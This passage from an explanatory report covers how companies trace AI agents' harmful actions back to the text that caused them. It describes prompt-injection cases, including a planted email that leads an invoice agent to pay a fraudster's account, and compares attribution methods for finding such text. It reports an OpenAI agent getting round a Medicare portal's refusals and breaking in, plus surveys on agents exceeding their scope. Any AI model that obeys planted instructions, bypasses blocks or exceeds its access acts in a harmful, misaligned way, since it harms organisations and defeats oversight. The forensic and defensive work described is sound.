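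3. Start a new session on the inference server, or rebuild its cache.
4. List the payments and messages that have already gone out, because a replay can't undo them.
5. Add the correct fact, replace the payment tool with a dummy and run the task again.

An agent that starts again without the correction in step 5 may misread the same receipt. Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which blind retries repeated the original errors. The company can also run the task several times without the correction to find out whether the misreading happened by chance.

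Step 3 is needed because of the leftover server cache described earlier. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had an agent read text that named an unauthorised recipient, then removed that text from the history. The agent then had to choose where to send a confidential document. It received the same request with either the old cache or a rebuilt one, so any difference in its choice had to come from the cache.

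These are the 25 failures in 63 cases mentioned earlier. Two of the seven models failed in all nine of their cases, and three never failed. Models failed in 7 of the 21 cases where the removed text only stated a recipient, without giving a command. The removed text represented an attacker's material, so the study doesn't measure how often an agent's own errors survive a rollback. But a discarded note such as "40 received" would stay in the cache in the same way.

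The built-in rollback function of LangGraph, a framework for building agents, also left the old cache in place. Caches that reuse only text present in the new request don't have this fault, so a company that runs its own models should check which kind its server uses.

### What each remedy saves and costs

| Remedy | What it saves | What it costs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned constraints | Most user instructions during compaction | A small-model call for each user message; removal of old constraints | False statements of fact |
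| Masking old results instead of summarising them | The exact original, which the agent can fetch again | Extra fetches; part of the server's cache | Errors in the agent's own notes |
| Authority labels | The limits on what a memory may authorise | A policy for every source, and usually a model call for each memory | False claims from sources with authority |
| A fresh context | A start without errors from the history | Correct work, user instructions and knowledge of what failed | Errors in persistent memory and instruction files |

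Pinning takes little time. In the ConPACT tests, extraction took at most 13 seconds for a history of 100,000 tokens and almost no time when there was only one user message.

Masking replaces old results with the placeholders described earlier, so no model rewrites or paraphrases them. The harness has to save anything the agent can't fetch again. Bhavsar points out that any change to earlier text invalidates the server's cache from that point on, and puts the saving from good caching at a factor of ten. Masking many results at once is therefore cheaper than masking one at each step.

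A fresh context removes the most errors, but it also removes the evidence of earlier failures. Bhavsar recommends keeping error messages in the context so that the agent doesn't repeat its mistakes. Also, if the invoice agent starts afresh for every invoice, no single context contains the day's total, so the payment tool has to enforce the spending limit.

### Errors that survive a paraphrase

Checks that compare strings work only as long as the error keeps a recognisable form. Suppose the receipt shows 14 pumps and nothing else, and the agent's note is wrong in one of two ways:

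| Check | "40 received" | "Delivery complete" |
|---|---|---|
| The note has a link to the receipt | Misses it | Misses it |
| The note's numbers are in the receipt | Catches it | Misses it |
| The memory hasn't expired | Misses it | Misses it |
| The note carries an authority label | Doesn't test truth | Doesn't test truth |
| A model compares the note with the receipt | Should catch it | Should catch it |
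| Code compares the received and invoiced quantities before payment | Stops the payment | Stops the payment |

Replay isn't in the table because it starts only after someone suspects an error. A search for "40 received" wouldn't find a note or summary that says "delivery complete", so the investigator has to follow the recorded links from the receipt to every note and summary made from it.

A monitoring model has the best chance of recognising a paraphrased error in a note, but it can make the same mistake as the agent, particularly if both are the same model and the receipt is hard to read. It should receive the original receipt rather than the agent's summary, or it will only check whether the agent's notes agree with each other. Comparing quantities in code avoids this problem because it ignores the notes, but a company can do this only for facts it holds as structured data.

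## Tracing an action back to the text behind it

Some errors get past every check, and a company may learn of one only when a supplier complains about a missing payment. An investigator then has to trace the payment back to the text that led the agent to make it. With a context log, the investigator can do most of this by looking up records, and needs an experiment only to find out which text changed the agent's decision.

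### The procedure

Li and colleagues divide an audit into four stages: locate a suspicious entry, trace it back to its source, trace forward to everything the source affected, and judge the result against recorded facts such as permissions and approvals. An investigator also has to save the evidence and test which text mattered. In practice the work goes as follows:

1. Preserve the evidence. Suspend the agent's payments and all scheduled deletion, copy the memory store before the agent rewrites it, and note the exact model version and settings.
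2. Start from the harmful action, and list the segments in the context of the call that produced it.
3. Follow the lineage of those segments back to the emails, files or tool results that could have supplied the harmful detail.
4. Replay the call without each candidate to find out which one mattered.
5. Search every other log for the hash of that text and for the memories made from it.
6. Remove the text and everything derived from it, then rerun the affected tasks from the last sound state, with a dummy payment tool.

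The first step is urgent, because scheduled deletion may be only days away from removing the text the investigator needs.

### A payment to the wrong account

Suppose a supplier telephones in October to say that nobody has paid invoice INV-4630, for €23,700. The payment system shows that the invoice agent paid it on 6 October, to an account ending in 7731. The supplier has never had such an account. (All names and figures in this case are illustrative.)

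The payment call had 34 segments in its context. A text search finds the account number in two of them, the invoice and a recalled memory. The supplier register, also in the context, has the old account. The investigator follows the memory back:

| Record | Date | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Action | 6 October | Payment to the account ending in 7731, with no approval from a person |
| Context assembly | 6 October | The harness loaded memory mem-207: "From October, this supplier's account ends in 7731" |
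| Memory write | 18 September | The agent made mem-207 from segment seg-0052; nobody verified it |
| Observation | 18 September | seg-0052 is the text of email 9021, labelled "outside party" |

The investigator now has two candidates, the note and the invoice. Replaying the payment call 20 times with each version of the context gives these results:

| Context | Payments to the new account |
|---|---|
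| Complete | 19 of 20 |
| Without the note | 3 of 20 |
| Without the account number on the invoice | 18 of 20 |
| Without either | 0 of 20 |

In the other replays, the agent paid the account in the register or passed the invoice to a clerk. The note therefore caused most of the change in the agent's behavior, and the text to search for is the email that led to the note.

According to the log, five other sessions also loaded mem-207. Two of them paid the same supplier, so another €31,200 went to the wrong account. The other three handled different suppliers, and the note probably had no effect on them. The email's hash also appears in the log of a second agent, a purchasing assistant that reads the same mailbox and has saved its own note.

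The fraudster may have sent a second email with a different greeting. A search by hash would miss it, so the investigator should also search for the account number, or for its keyed hash if the log masks account numbers. Another agent's harness may have trimmed the same email differently, so the investigator should search for the hash of the original as well as the hash of the text the model received.

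The trace ends at an email from outside the company. The log can't show whether a criminal forged the supplier's address or took over its mailbox, so somebody has to ask the supplier.

### Measuring influence by removal

The replays in the example use a method called leave-one-out. The influence of a segment is the drop in the probability of the output when that segment is missing:

*influence of segment i = p(output | whole context) − p(output | context without segment i)*

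For the note, this is 0.95 − 0.15 = 0.80. For the account number on the invoice, it is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

The investigator has to choose carefully which part of the output to trace. If the question were "did the agent pay?", the whole invoice would score very high, because there would be no payment without it. *AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu et al., 2026) criticises removal tests because they report legitimate material as a possible source of the attack when that material also affects the action. The useful question here is which account the agent paid. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah et al., 2024) shows how to narrow the question in this way, by measuring the probability of one selected part of the response given everything the model wrote before it.

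They also distinguish text that caused a statement from text that supports it. A search for text that supports the mistaken note "40 received" finds nothing, but a removal test should identify the misread receipt, which the investigator needs to check.

Leave-one-out needs one call for each segment and one for the complete context, so the 34 segments in the example take 35 calls if the model's server can report the probability of a given output. Many commercial services don't report it, and the investigator then has to estimate it from repeated runs. At 20 runs for each version of the context, testing every segment would take 700 calls. Because the investigator followed the lineage first, only four versions needed testing, which took 80 calls.

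#### Why copies defeat the simple test

Leave-one-out has the weakness with duplicated information mentioned earlier: two notes with the new account would both score close to zero.

In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) planted the same instruction five times in documents of about 11,000 words. They split the documents into 100-word passages and used each tracing method they tested to pick the five most influential. Only 17% of the passages picked by leave-one-out contained any of the planted text.

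The context log's lineage shows which segments come from the same email, so the investigator can remove them all together. The agent's working notes from the same run should be removed too, because if the agent copied the account number into its notes at step 5, removing only the memory at step 9 won't stop the payment. Alternatively, the investigator can start the replay at the call where the memory first entered the context.

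### Methods for long contexts

Without lineage, an investigator may have hundreds of passages and not know which belong together. Several methods estimate influence in that situation with fewer calls or better accuracy than leave-one-out.

#### ContextCite

ContextCite removes many random combinations of segments and fits a simple model to the results:

1. It chooses a random subset of the segments, so that each has an even chance of staying in.
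2. It measures the probability *p* that the model gives its original output with only that subset.
3. It repeats this, typically between 32 and 256 times.
4. It fits a linear model to the results:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *vᵢ* is 1 if segment *i* stayed in and 0 if it didn't, *b* is a constant, and the weight *wᵢ* is the segment's score. The logarithm turns a probability, limited to between 0 and 1, into a number of any size, which suits a linear model better.

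In one of Cohen-Wang and colleagues' examples, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences, whereas leave-one-out would need 99 calls. This works because the fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) explains that there are few weights to find because a model often relies on only a few sources for any one statement.

When a planted instruction had changed the answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, but the main tests used small models from 2024. Its linear model also assumes that the effects of separate texts add up, which may not hold when an output needs two texts together.

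#### TracLLM

Shapley values, a measure from game theory, account for the effects of passages in combination. The method adds the passages to the context one at a time in random order, records how much each raises the probability of the output, and averages the results over many orders. For 200 passages and five orders, that takes about 1,000 model calls.

TracLLM reduces the number of calls by searching in groups. It splits the context into a few groups, scores each one, keeps the highest-scoring groups, splits those in half and repeats until each group is a single passage. With the same five orders, it would need about 300 calls to find five passages among 200. It also averages only the highest scores from the different orders, because a passage that completes a chain of reasoning has an effect only when the rest of the chain is already present.

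#### AttnTrace

*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses attention weights, the numbers inside the model that determine how strongly each new word draws on each earlier one. A plain average of these weights is unreliable because much of the attention goes to a few tokens, such as full stops, and because attention spreads out when several planted texts steer the model toward the same output. AttnTrace therefore counts only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets of the context, so that planted texts split the attention less often.

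The same Pennsylvania State University group built TracLLM and AttnTrace and tested both against other methods. In the table, precision is the share of named passages that contained planted text. The first test is the one with five planted instructions. The second used 50 retrieved texts, five of which contained false information.

| Method | Precision, instructions | Seconds | Precision, false information | Seconds |
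|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 22% | 2 | 68% | 1 |
| Remove one passage at a time | 17% | 192 | 27% | 27 |
| Keep one passage at a time | 94% | 4 | 77% | 2 |
| Shapley values | 68% | 456 | 75% | 146 |
| ContextCite (500 removals) | 72% | 411 | 74% | 170 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 404 | 80% | 135 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 22 | 95% | 8 |

Keeping only one passage at a time did surprisingly well, and it is simple enough to try first. It works when a single text is enough to produce the output. It would fail if one note told the agent to use "the account in the supplier's latest email" and the account number appeared only in that email. When the group planted pairs of texts that worked together, TracLLM found 91–98% of them and AttnTrace found 98–99%.

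As the first row shows, asking the agent why it paid is not enough, because planted text can also tell the model which sources to cite.

These figures come from the developers' own tests, on a model with only 8 billion parameters. Attention may also be a less reliable guide in other models. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a plain attention average came close to ContextCite on one small model and did quite poorly on another. For the invoice agent, the method is good enough to choose candidates for a replay, but not to replace the replay.

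### When the call can't be repeated exactly

A single replay proves little, because answers can vary even with identical inputs, as they did in the MetaPermit test. Twenty replays are enough to detect an effect as large as the note's, where payments fell from 19 to 3. A drop only to 14 could have been due to chance, since a gap at least that large would appear about 9% of the time even if the note had no effect.

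Everything else in the replay has to stay the same, so the investigator should send the stored request rather than run the searches again. The replay also needs the original tool descriptions and settings.

After a provider retires a model, nobody outside the provider can repeat a call to it. Hosted models also rarely expose their attention weights. One workaround is to trace the output with an open model instead. Wang and colleagues did this for outputs from GPT-5 and other closed models, using the small Llama model from their other tests, and found 87–92% of the passages with planted instructions. Removing the five passages that AttnTrace identified cut the attack's success rate on GPT-5 from 60% to zero.

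In another test, GPT-4o-mini reviewed an 18,350-word research paper that contained a hidden instruction to praise it. The stand-in ranked the passage containing that instruction first in 36 seconds.

A stand-in model works well here because the planted instructions were blunt, and nearly any model would react to them. It is less reliable for tracing an agent's own mistake, since a different model might not misread the receipt. *AttriBoT* (2024), a study of ways to approximate leave-one-out with less computation, also reports that smaller stand-ins match the original model's attributions less closely.

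A stand-in is therefore best used to suggest candidates, which the investigator then tests on the original model while it is still available. For a model that doesn't return probabilities, Wang and colleagues compare the wording of the new output with the old. With an invoice agent, the investigator only needs to check which account it tried to pay. Companies should run these tests as soon as they discover an incident. If the original model is no longer available, investigators can still report where the account number came from, but they should describe the note's effect on the decision as probable.

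### Attacks that cause several actions

One planted text can lead to several actions, and the one that raises the alarm may be the least important. Yao and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that a user asks to download a software release and upload it to a repository. The release page contains a hidden instruction. During the task, the agent also registers an attacker's access key, and it later clears its own working memory. An investigator who notices only the cleared memory still needs to find the key, because the attacker can use it to get in.

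Following data from call to call doesn't connect these actions, because the command that clears the memory takes no input from the one that registers the key. Yao and colleagues' system, AgentTracer, connects them by purpose:

1. It takes the part of the log between the suspicious action and the user request before it.
2. A language model reads the agent's recorded reasoning and links each tool call to the material that prompted it.
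3. The model works out what the user's request permits, including ordinary supporting steps such as finding a file before sending it.
4. It marks each call whose action, target or conditions go beyond that.
5. AgentTracer follows the marked calls back to the first one. If that call drew on outside content, AgentTracer reports the content as the source of the attack.

In 94.2% of 600 successful attacks, AgentTracer found the exact log line where the planted text had entered. It found 90.3% of the malicious calls, and 93.6% of the calls it reported were malicious. Yao and colleagues mixed the attacks into a log with 9,000 harmless tool calls, but step 1 removes most of those, so they probably made the task only slightly harder. Many errors came from the model misreading the agent's reasoning, for example when the agent used two names for the same file.

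The method needs the agent's reasoning, which some companies can't or don't log. It would also probably get the bank account case wrong. The email arrived in September, long before the request that led to the payment, so step 1 would leave it out. The harness loaded the note without a tool call, so AgentTracer wouldn't count the note as outside content and would attribute the payment to an agent error. A log that links memories to their sources would connect the note to the email.

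### How poorly ordinary traces support attribution

Most companies don't have such a log, and finding the cause of a failure in an ordinary trace is difficult. Who&When is a collection of logs from failed runs of multi-agent systems, and the task is to name the agent and the step responsible. The best of three initial methods found the right step in only 14.2% of cases, according to Shah and Kathrotia. They also report that even models with long context windows did poorly on TRAIL, a set of traces with errors marked by people.

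DeFA, a later method, builds a graph of which events depended on which, then traces the failure backwards through it. On Who&When, it identified both the agent and the step at fault more accurately than the methods it was compared with. DeFA has to infer the dependencies from the trace, but a harness that records lineage can supply them directly.

Failures without an error message are the hardest to trace. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of software patches that passed their tests but contained security flaws. The flaw rarely originated in the step that edited the code. Judges agreed more readily on the kind of mistake that caused the flaw than on the step where it occurred, and they agreed least when the trace kept only the final file. A wrong payment that matches its paperwork also produces no error message, so the log should include intermediate notes and summaries as well as the result.

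The best results from 2026 are far higher than 14.2%. AgentTracer reached 94.2%, and the best results in the tests by Zhu and Pu and by Shah and Kathrotia, described earlier, were higher still. But in all three tests the researchers knew the cause of each failure because they had built the failures or taken them from attack benchmarks, and the traces contained the information each method needed. The results therefore don't show progress on the Who&When task, though they do suggest that a better record, particularly one with lineage, helps a great deal.

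### Graphs for a human reviewer

Even a good record can be hard to review, because a long session may contain thousands of events. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) proposes a graph that lets a reviewer start from a claim the agent made and follow links to the evidence. The system runs beside an unmodified coding agent and copies its transcript. A script turns the transcript into records, then a language model groups the records into pieces of work and phases, and connects them with labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

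In one of their two case studies, an agent added a function to a Python library and reported that its tests had passed. The graph showed two separate test runs, the first covering the main function and the second covering a fix for missing data that the agent had added later. The agent's final message didn't make clear which test supported which part of the claim, but a reviewer could see this in the graph.

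For the invoice agent, a reviewer could start from "40 received", follow the "supports" link to the warehouse receipt and find 14. A missing "checked by" link would show that nothing had compared the two numbers.

Kim and colleagues didn't test whether reviewers find more errors or work faster with the graph. They also acknowledge that the model may group records wrongly or draw the wrong links, so the display keeps the original records one click away. Reviewers need those records because a "supports" link reflects the model's judgment that one thing justifies another. In the bank account case, the model might well mark the note as supporting the payment. The payment would then look properly documented unless the graph also showed the note's label, "outside party".

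## What executives can see of agents' permissions and data access

Executives who decide how many agents a company runs, and what those agents may open, won't study the graph behind a single payment. They depend on summaries, which often include the claim that only 21% of executives have complete visibility into their agents' permissions, tool use and data access. That figure was probably the answer to a different question originally.

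### Where the 21% came from

Akto, which sells security software for agents, surveyed security leaders in 2025. On its results page, *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025), the 21% refers to an inventory, a list of a company's agents and their connections. In Akto's press release (2025), the same number refers to visibility. The trade outlet Digital Commerce 360 used the visibility wording in one article and the inventory wording in the next. In March 2026, Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* reported a similar statement from a briefing by the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group behind a security standard for agents. MCP in the table is the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools.

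| Where the 21% appears | What the 21% have | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Akto's report page | A fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of agents and MCP connections | More than 100 security leaders and architects |
| Akto's press release, 8 December 2025 | Full visibility into agents' actions, tool calls or data access | "Hundreds" of security leaders |
| Digital Commerce 360, first article | Complete visibility across behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access | "Hundreds" of security leaders |
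| Digital Commerce 360, second article | A complete, up-to-date inventory of agents, tools and connections | More than 100 security and AI leaders |
| AIUC-1 briefing, as reported by Help Net Security | Complete visibility into permissions, tool use or data access patterns | "Executives" |

In *The State of Agentic AI Security 2025*, written for Akto's own site, Vineet (2025) reports that 21% keep a full inventory and concludes from this that the other 79% have blind spots in which agents touch data the security team can't fully observe. But an inventory shows what agents can access, not what they read.

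Vineet also says that 79% of organisations have no formal governance policy for agents, which is exactly 100% minus 21%. That could be a coincidence, or Akto may have used one answer for two claims.

Akto's survey is the most likely source of the figure in the AIUC-1 briefing, because the wording is very close to that of Digital Commerce 360's first article. This is uncertain because Help Net Security gives no source for the figure, though it names the consultancy EY as the source of another number in the briefing. In any case, the briefing isn't independent confirmation, since it comes from an interested party. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up with $15 million in seed funding, issues the standard, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*.

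Other writers have since attributed the figure to different sources. SupraWall's *80% of Organizations Report Risky AI Agent Behaviors* credits the briefing's wording to the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that surveys security staff. Claw Times, a news aggregator, attributes a 21% figure for "runtime visibility" to a survey of 919 people by the software company Gravitee, though that may be a separate finding that happens to match. An executive who sees the figure in several places could easily assume that several studies agree.

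If 100 people answered Akto's question, sampling error alone would put the true share anywhere from about 13% to 29%. With 300 people, the range would be 16% to 26%. Both ranges assume a random sample of companies, which a vendor's survey of security leaders is unlikely to be. The result shows only that in late 2025 most of a small group of security leaders said their organisations had no complete list of agents. It isn't evidence of what executives see.

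### Eight surveys from 2026

Newer surveys are larger, and some have better questions. Help Net Security reported four of them: Aembit's in *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026), Illumio's in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, Delinea's in *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*, and 1Password's in *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved*. Okta published its results in *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), and Kiteworks' *AI Agents Now Touch Twice the Data Anyone Approved* gives the sample and percentages. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) covers the research firm EMA's survey for Cequence. The figures for Token Security's survey come from The Paypers' *CSA survey finds that 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents*, and those for Zenity's come from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI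 Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) and its announcement.

The questions below are paraphrases, and a dash marks a missing sample size.

| Sponsor | Who answered | Date (2026) | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illumio | 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | – | Do you have visibility into how AI accesses data and systems? | 84% |
| | | | Can you see and audit every action an agent takes? | 49% |
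| Delinea | IT staff (–) | – | Can you always trace AI access to sensitive data to the person who authorised it? | 36% |
| 1Password | 1,000 security and engineering staff at large US firms | May–June | Do your agents reach data outside their approval? | About 40% |
| Okta | 306 security executives | – | Are you confident that you can identify every agent? | 47% |
| | | | Control what agents access? | 46% |
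| | | | Authorise what they do? | 45% |
| Cequence (run by EMA) | 202 IT and security leaders | Published August | Are you confident that agents have no more access than they need? | 94% |
| | | | Do you enforce that? | 33% |
| Aembit (run by the Cloud Security Alliance) | 228 IT and security professionals | January | Do you have moderate or high confidence that agents' access is properly scoped? | 57% |
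| Token Security (run by the Cloud Security Alliance) | 418 IT and security professionals | January | Are you confident that you can monitor agents? | 68% |
| | | | Have you found agents you didn't know about? | 82% |
| Zenity (run by the Cloud Security Alliance) | – | Published April | Do you have high confidence that you can detect threats specific to agents? | 16% |

People can cite survey results to argue either that companies have their agents under control (94%) or that they don't (16%). The figures differ mostly because the survey questions differed.

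#### Broad questions and narrow ones

Illumio asked the same people both questions. Since 84% claimed visibility and 49% could audit every action, at least 35% claimed visibility but couldn't audit everything. By the same subtraction, at least 61% of respondents in EMA's survey were confident about their agents' access but hadn't enforced the limit. In the Token Security survey, at least half of the respondents must have been confident in their monitoring and also found an agent nobody had told them about (68% + 82% − 100% = 50%).

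Nearly all the IT and security leaders in Delinea's survey (99.7%) had a formal policy on the data that AI tools may access, so a board that asks whether one exists will almost always hear yes. But only 57% said the policy was documented and enforced well enough for them to understand what was permitted, and about 51% of organisations checked access against it in real time. Fewer than one in five had detected their most recent out-of-scope access as it happened.

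Survey questions about incidents vary just as much. EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act beyond their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). The Cloud Security Alliance reports that only 8% of respondents to Zenity's survey said their agents never exceed their permissions. But when Illumio asked about particular events in the past year, such as an agent getting into data it shouldn't have seen, only about a quarter reported each one. To answer "never" in Zenity's survey, respondents have to rule out every small overreach, while to report an event in Illumio's, they have to remember it.

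Pogorelec (2026) reports in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* that 87% of the 3,600 respondents to the newest of these surveys pointed to a gap in approval and control. The large sample doesn't make up for the vague question, since few people in charge of any control would say that it couldn't be improved.

In a 2025 survey of 921 cybersecurity and IT professionals, described by CyberNewswire, 13% claimed strong visibility into how AI systems handle sensitive data. Illumio's figure of 84% a year later can't be compared directly with this one, because Illumio asked different people and left the word "strong" out of its question.

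#### Executives and engineers

Answers also vary by job title, though it is hard to say by how much. In a July 2025 survey, 34% of executives reportedly knew what data their agents accessed, compared with 71% of IT staff. The survey is old, and nobody had checked the IT staff's self-reported answers against a log. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) found that companies' rules on AI use were less clear than leaders believed.

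Confidence doesn't simply grow with seniority. The security executives Okta surveyed were much less confident than the decision-makers in Illumio's survey, perhaps because Okta asked about every agent. Among the executives in Okta's survey who were fully confident that they knew where their agents were, roughly 80% were still highly concerned about excessive access. Their concern was reasonable, since an inventory of agents doesn't limit what those agents can access.

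Engineers can supply details that a percentage leaves out. One network administrator told 1Password that an agent had used an expired credential and that nobody knew until a major outage. Finding the cause took a long time because the company kept almost no audit trail for non-human accounts. Before the outage, an executive there might have sincerely reported good visibility into what agents could access.

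#### Sponsors who sell the remedy

Survey sponsors tend to report problems that their own products solve. Token Security sells software that discovers agents, and its survey found that most companies had undiscovered agents. 1Password is building a system that issues credentials to agents, and its survey found that 40% of developers give agents persistent access. Akto, which reported the finding about inventories, also sells agent discovery software.

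Sponsors can get this result through their choice of questions, without inventing any answers. Token Security paid for its survey and helped write the questionnaire, while the Cloud Security Alliance's analysts analyzed the results. That arrangement keeps the sponsor out of the calculations but not out of the choice of topic. These surveys are therefore more useful for comparing two answers from the same people than for any single percentage. A sponsor could still choose two questions to produce a gap, but respondents have less reason to understate their own confidence.

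### Measurements of tools and traffic

Measurements avoid the errors people make when judging their own companies, but the choice of what to measure introduces other biases. The security company Reco analysed 500 published MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach tools. SecurityBrief UK reports that 62% of them could both read local files and send data out over the network. Half of the agent tools in the sample could also run shell commands.

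Reco's figures describe what the tools could do, not what agents did with them. Published servers also include many that few companies have installed, and the sample can't include private connectors companies write for themselves.

Telemetry from customers' systems, such as Datadog's figures on prompts, counts real activity, but only at companies that bought a monitoring product and connected their agents to it. Those companies probably watch their agents more closely than most. The telemetry also misses agents that bypass the product, so a vendor's estimate of unknown agents is likely to be too low for its customers and could understate the number at other companies even more.

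### What the surveys leave out

The results in the table don't show what share of companies record what enters an agent's context. The questions cover which agents exist, what they may open and what they did. A company could answer yes to all of them and still be unable to tell whether the invoice agent had the warehouse receipt in its context when it approved a payment.

The nearest figure comes from Akto. Vineet writes that 38% of organisations monitor AI traffic end to end, and lists prompts, tool calls and outputs as examples. If "prompts" means the full request to the model, those companies have most of a simple context log. If it means only what a user typed, they don't have the retrieved documents. Respondents could have read it either way. Digital Commerce 360 gives a third reading, describing the same 38% as monitoring agents' decisions.

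Two other surveys asked about the content itself. Okta asked people which types of information they had entered, uploaded or shared with an AI tool in the past six months, but an agent finds most of its material on its own. 1Password asked developers whether an agent had ever taken an unintended action after following instructions hidden in a web page, document, email or tool output, and 47% said yes. The true share could be higher, because developers could report only the cases where they noticed the action and connected it to the text, although some may have blamed hidden instructions for an ordinary mistake.

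Like its predecessors, the 2027 questionnaire *AI Agent Security & Identity* begins with questions about how many agents a company has, which systems they can access, how they authenticate and whether they have defined permission scopes. A useful addition would be a question whose answer respondents would have to look up: "For the last consequential action your agent took, could you list the documents the model had received?"

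### Who owns an agent

Someone has to declare what data an agent needs before anyone can say that it reads too much, and in many companies nobody has that job. In Zenity's survey, only 15% of respondents said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. When an agent does something unintended, the companies in Aembit's survey hold different people responsible:

| Who is responsible | Share of companies |
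|---|---|
| Security or IT | 28% |
| Development or engineering | 25% |
| Business or product owners | 18% |
| Unsure | 15% |

1Password found similar disagreement. It reported that 65% of respondents thought accountability should rest with someone other than the person who holds it now, and 5% said the agent itself was accountable.

Two people quoted by Help Net Security disagree about who the owner should be. Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio argues that the business leader who approved the use should own the outcome, while the head of security should own the limits on the agent and the means to stop it. He thinks security becomes the owner by default when nobody else is named, and that this is a mistake. Jason Meller of 1Password would hold whoever authorised the agent's access responsible, regardless of who wrote the prompts.

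Under Nandakumara's rule, the head of accounts payable is accountable for the invoice agent. Under Meller's, it is the administrator who granted access to the whole finance drive because that was easiest. The head of accounts payable knows which documents the task needs but may not know that the drive contains payroll data, while the administrator knows what the grant covers but not whether the agent needs it. The company should name one owner for the agent and record who approved each grant, so that both people are accountable when the agent reads an overtime sheet. Delinea's 36% figure suggests that most companies can't always record who approved each grant.

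Naming an owner helps less if logs can't distinguish the agent from other programs or people. In Aembit's survey, which let companies report several methods, 43% had agents that used a shared or generic service account, 31% let agents work under a person's identity, and only 36% gave agents their own identities. If the invoice agent shares an account with a nightly backup, the file store's log will show only that "finance-service" opened the payroll folder, and the agent's owner can reasonably attribute this to the backup.

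Regulators are starting to expect a named person to be accountable for the outcomes of AI in finance. Nandakumara cites Britain's senior managers regime and the Australian regulator APRA as examples.

### The Medicare portal, from access to report

Even when a company has records of an incident, the news can take months to reach someone who can act on it. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the safeguards usual in public models. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from documents tabled in parliament. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the incident was reported to the signals directorate.

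| Australian date (2026) | What happened | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the US) | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Services Australia reports the incident to the Australian Signals Directorate | 88 |
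| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and other central bodies know | 92 |

The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said its agent read parts of internal program files and settings, and that its review found no evidence of access to patient records. In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the deputy prime minister calls the impact "relatively minor". A more damaging intrusion could have taken the same route and the same time.

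The longest delay came before OpenAI knew about the incident. OpenAI found it in a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it began after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Some record of the June run must have existed for the review to find, but no person or automated rule was reading it at the time. According to the Prime Minister, the portal had refused the agent's requests before the agent got round the blocks. Agents normally receive refusals as tool results, so an alert for repeated refusals followed by a success at the same address might have caught this incident within minutes. Websites often refuse harmless requests, so someone would have to measure how many false alarms the alert produced.

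OpenAI then chose to wait at least 29 days before notifying agencies. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said that it had wanted to give them a detailed account once the investigation was complete, and that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian side took nine more days to inform the Prime Minister's office. The email spent almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day, and the team then had to confirm that the weakness was real.

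A single "response time" figure would combine these delays, which have different remedies. The remedy for OpenAI's first 54 days is better detection, for the following month it is a rule on when to notify outsiders, and for Services Australia's nine days it is a faster way to pass on warnings.

### A one-page report

An executive could ask for five figures each quarter that come from logs and settings instead of opinions:

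| Line | Formula | Data source |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | Agents whose owner confirmed them this quarter ÷ all agents found | Inventory, checked against credentials, gateway logs and providers' usage records |
| Model calls with a full context log | Calls with a complete record ÷ all calls in providers' usage records | Context log and providers' usage records |
| Data read outside declared need | The outside share defined earlier (tokens from undeclared classes ÷ all data tokens) | Context log and owners' declarations |
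| Time to detection | Time when someone confirmed the incident − time of the first improper read or action | Incident records and log timestamps |
| Grants left after tasks end | Grants still active a day after their task ended ÷ all grants for tasks that ended | Permission settings and the harness's task records |

A hypothetical company's report might look like this (all figures are illustrative):

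| Line | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agents with a named owner | 45 of 50 (90%) | 51 of 68 (75%) |
| Model calls with a full context log | 825,000 of 1.5 million (55%) | 1.26 million of 1.8 million (70%) |
| Data read outside declared need | 4% | 9% |
| Time to detection, median and longest | 5 hours; 2 days | 3 hours; 54 days |
| Grants left after tasks end | 60 of 200 (30%) | 33 of 240 (14%) |

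Three of the five lines seem to have got worse, at least in part, but the company may be better off. It found 18 more agents this quarter by comparing its inventory with the providers' usage records, and most of them had no owner. It also logged more calls, so it could see outside reading it had previously missed. If executives demand that every line improve each quarter, staff will learn to stop looking for these problems.

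#### How people could game each line

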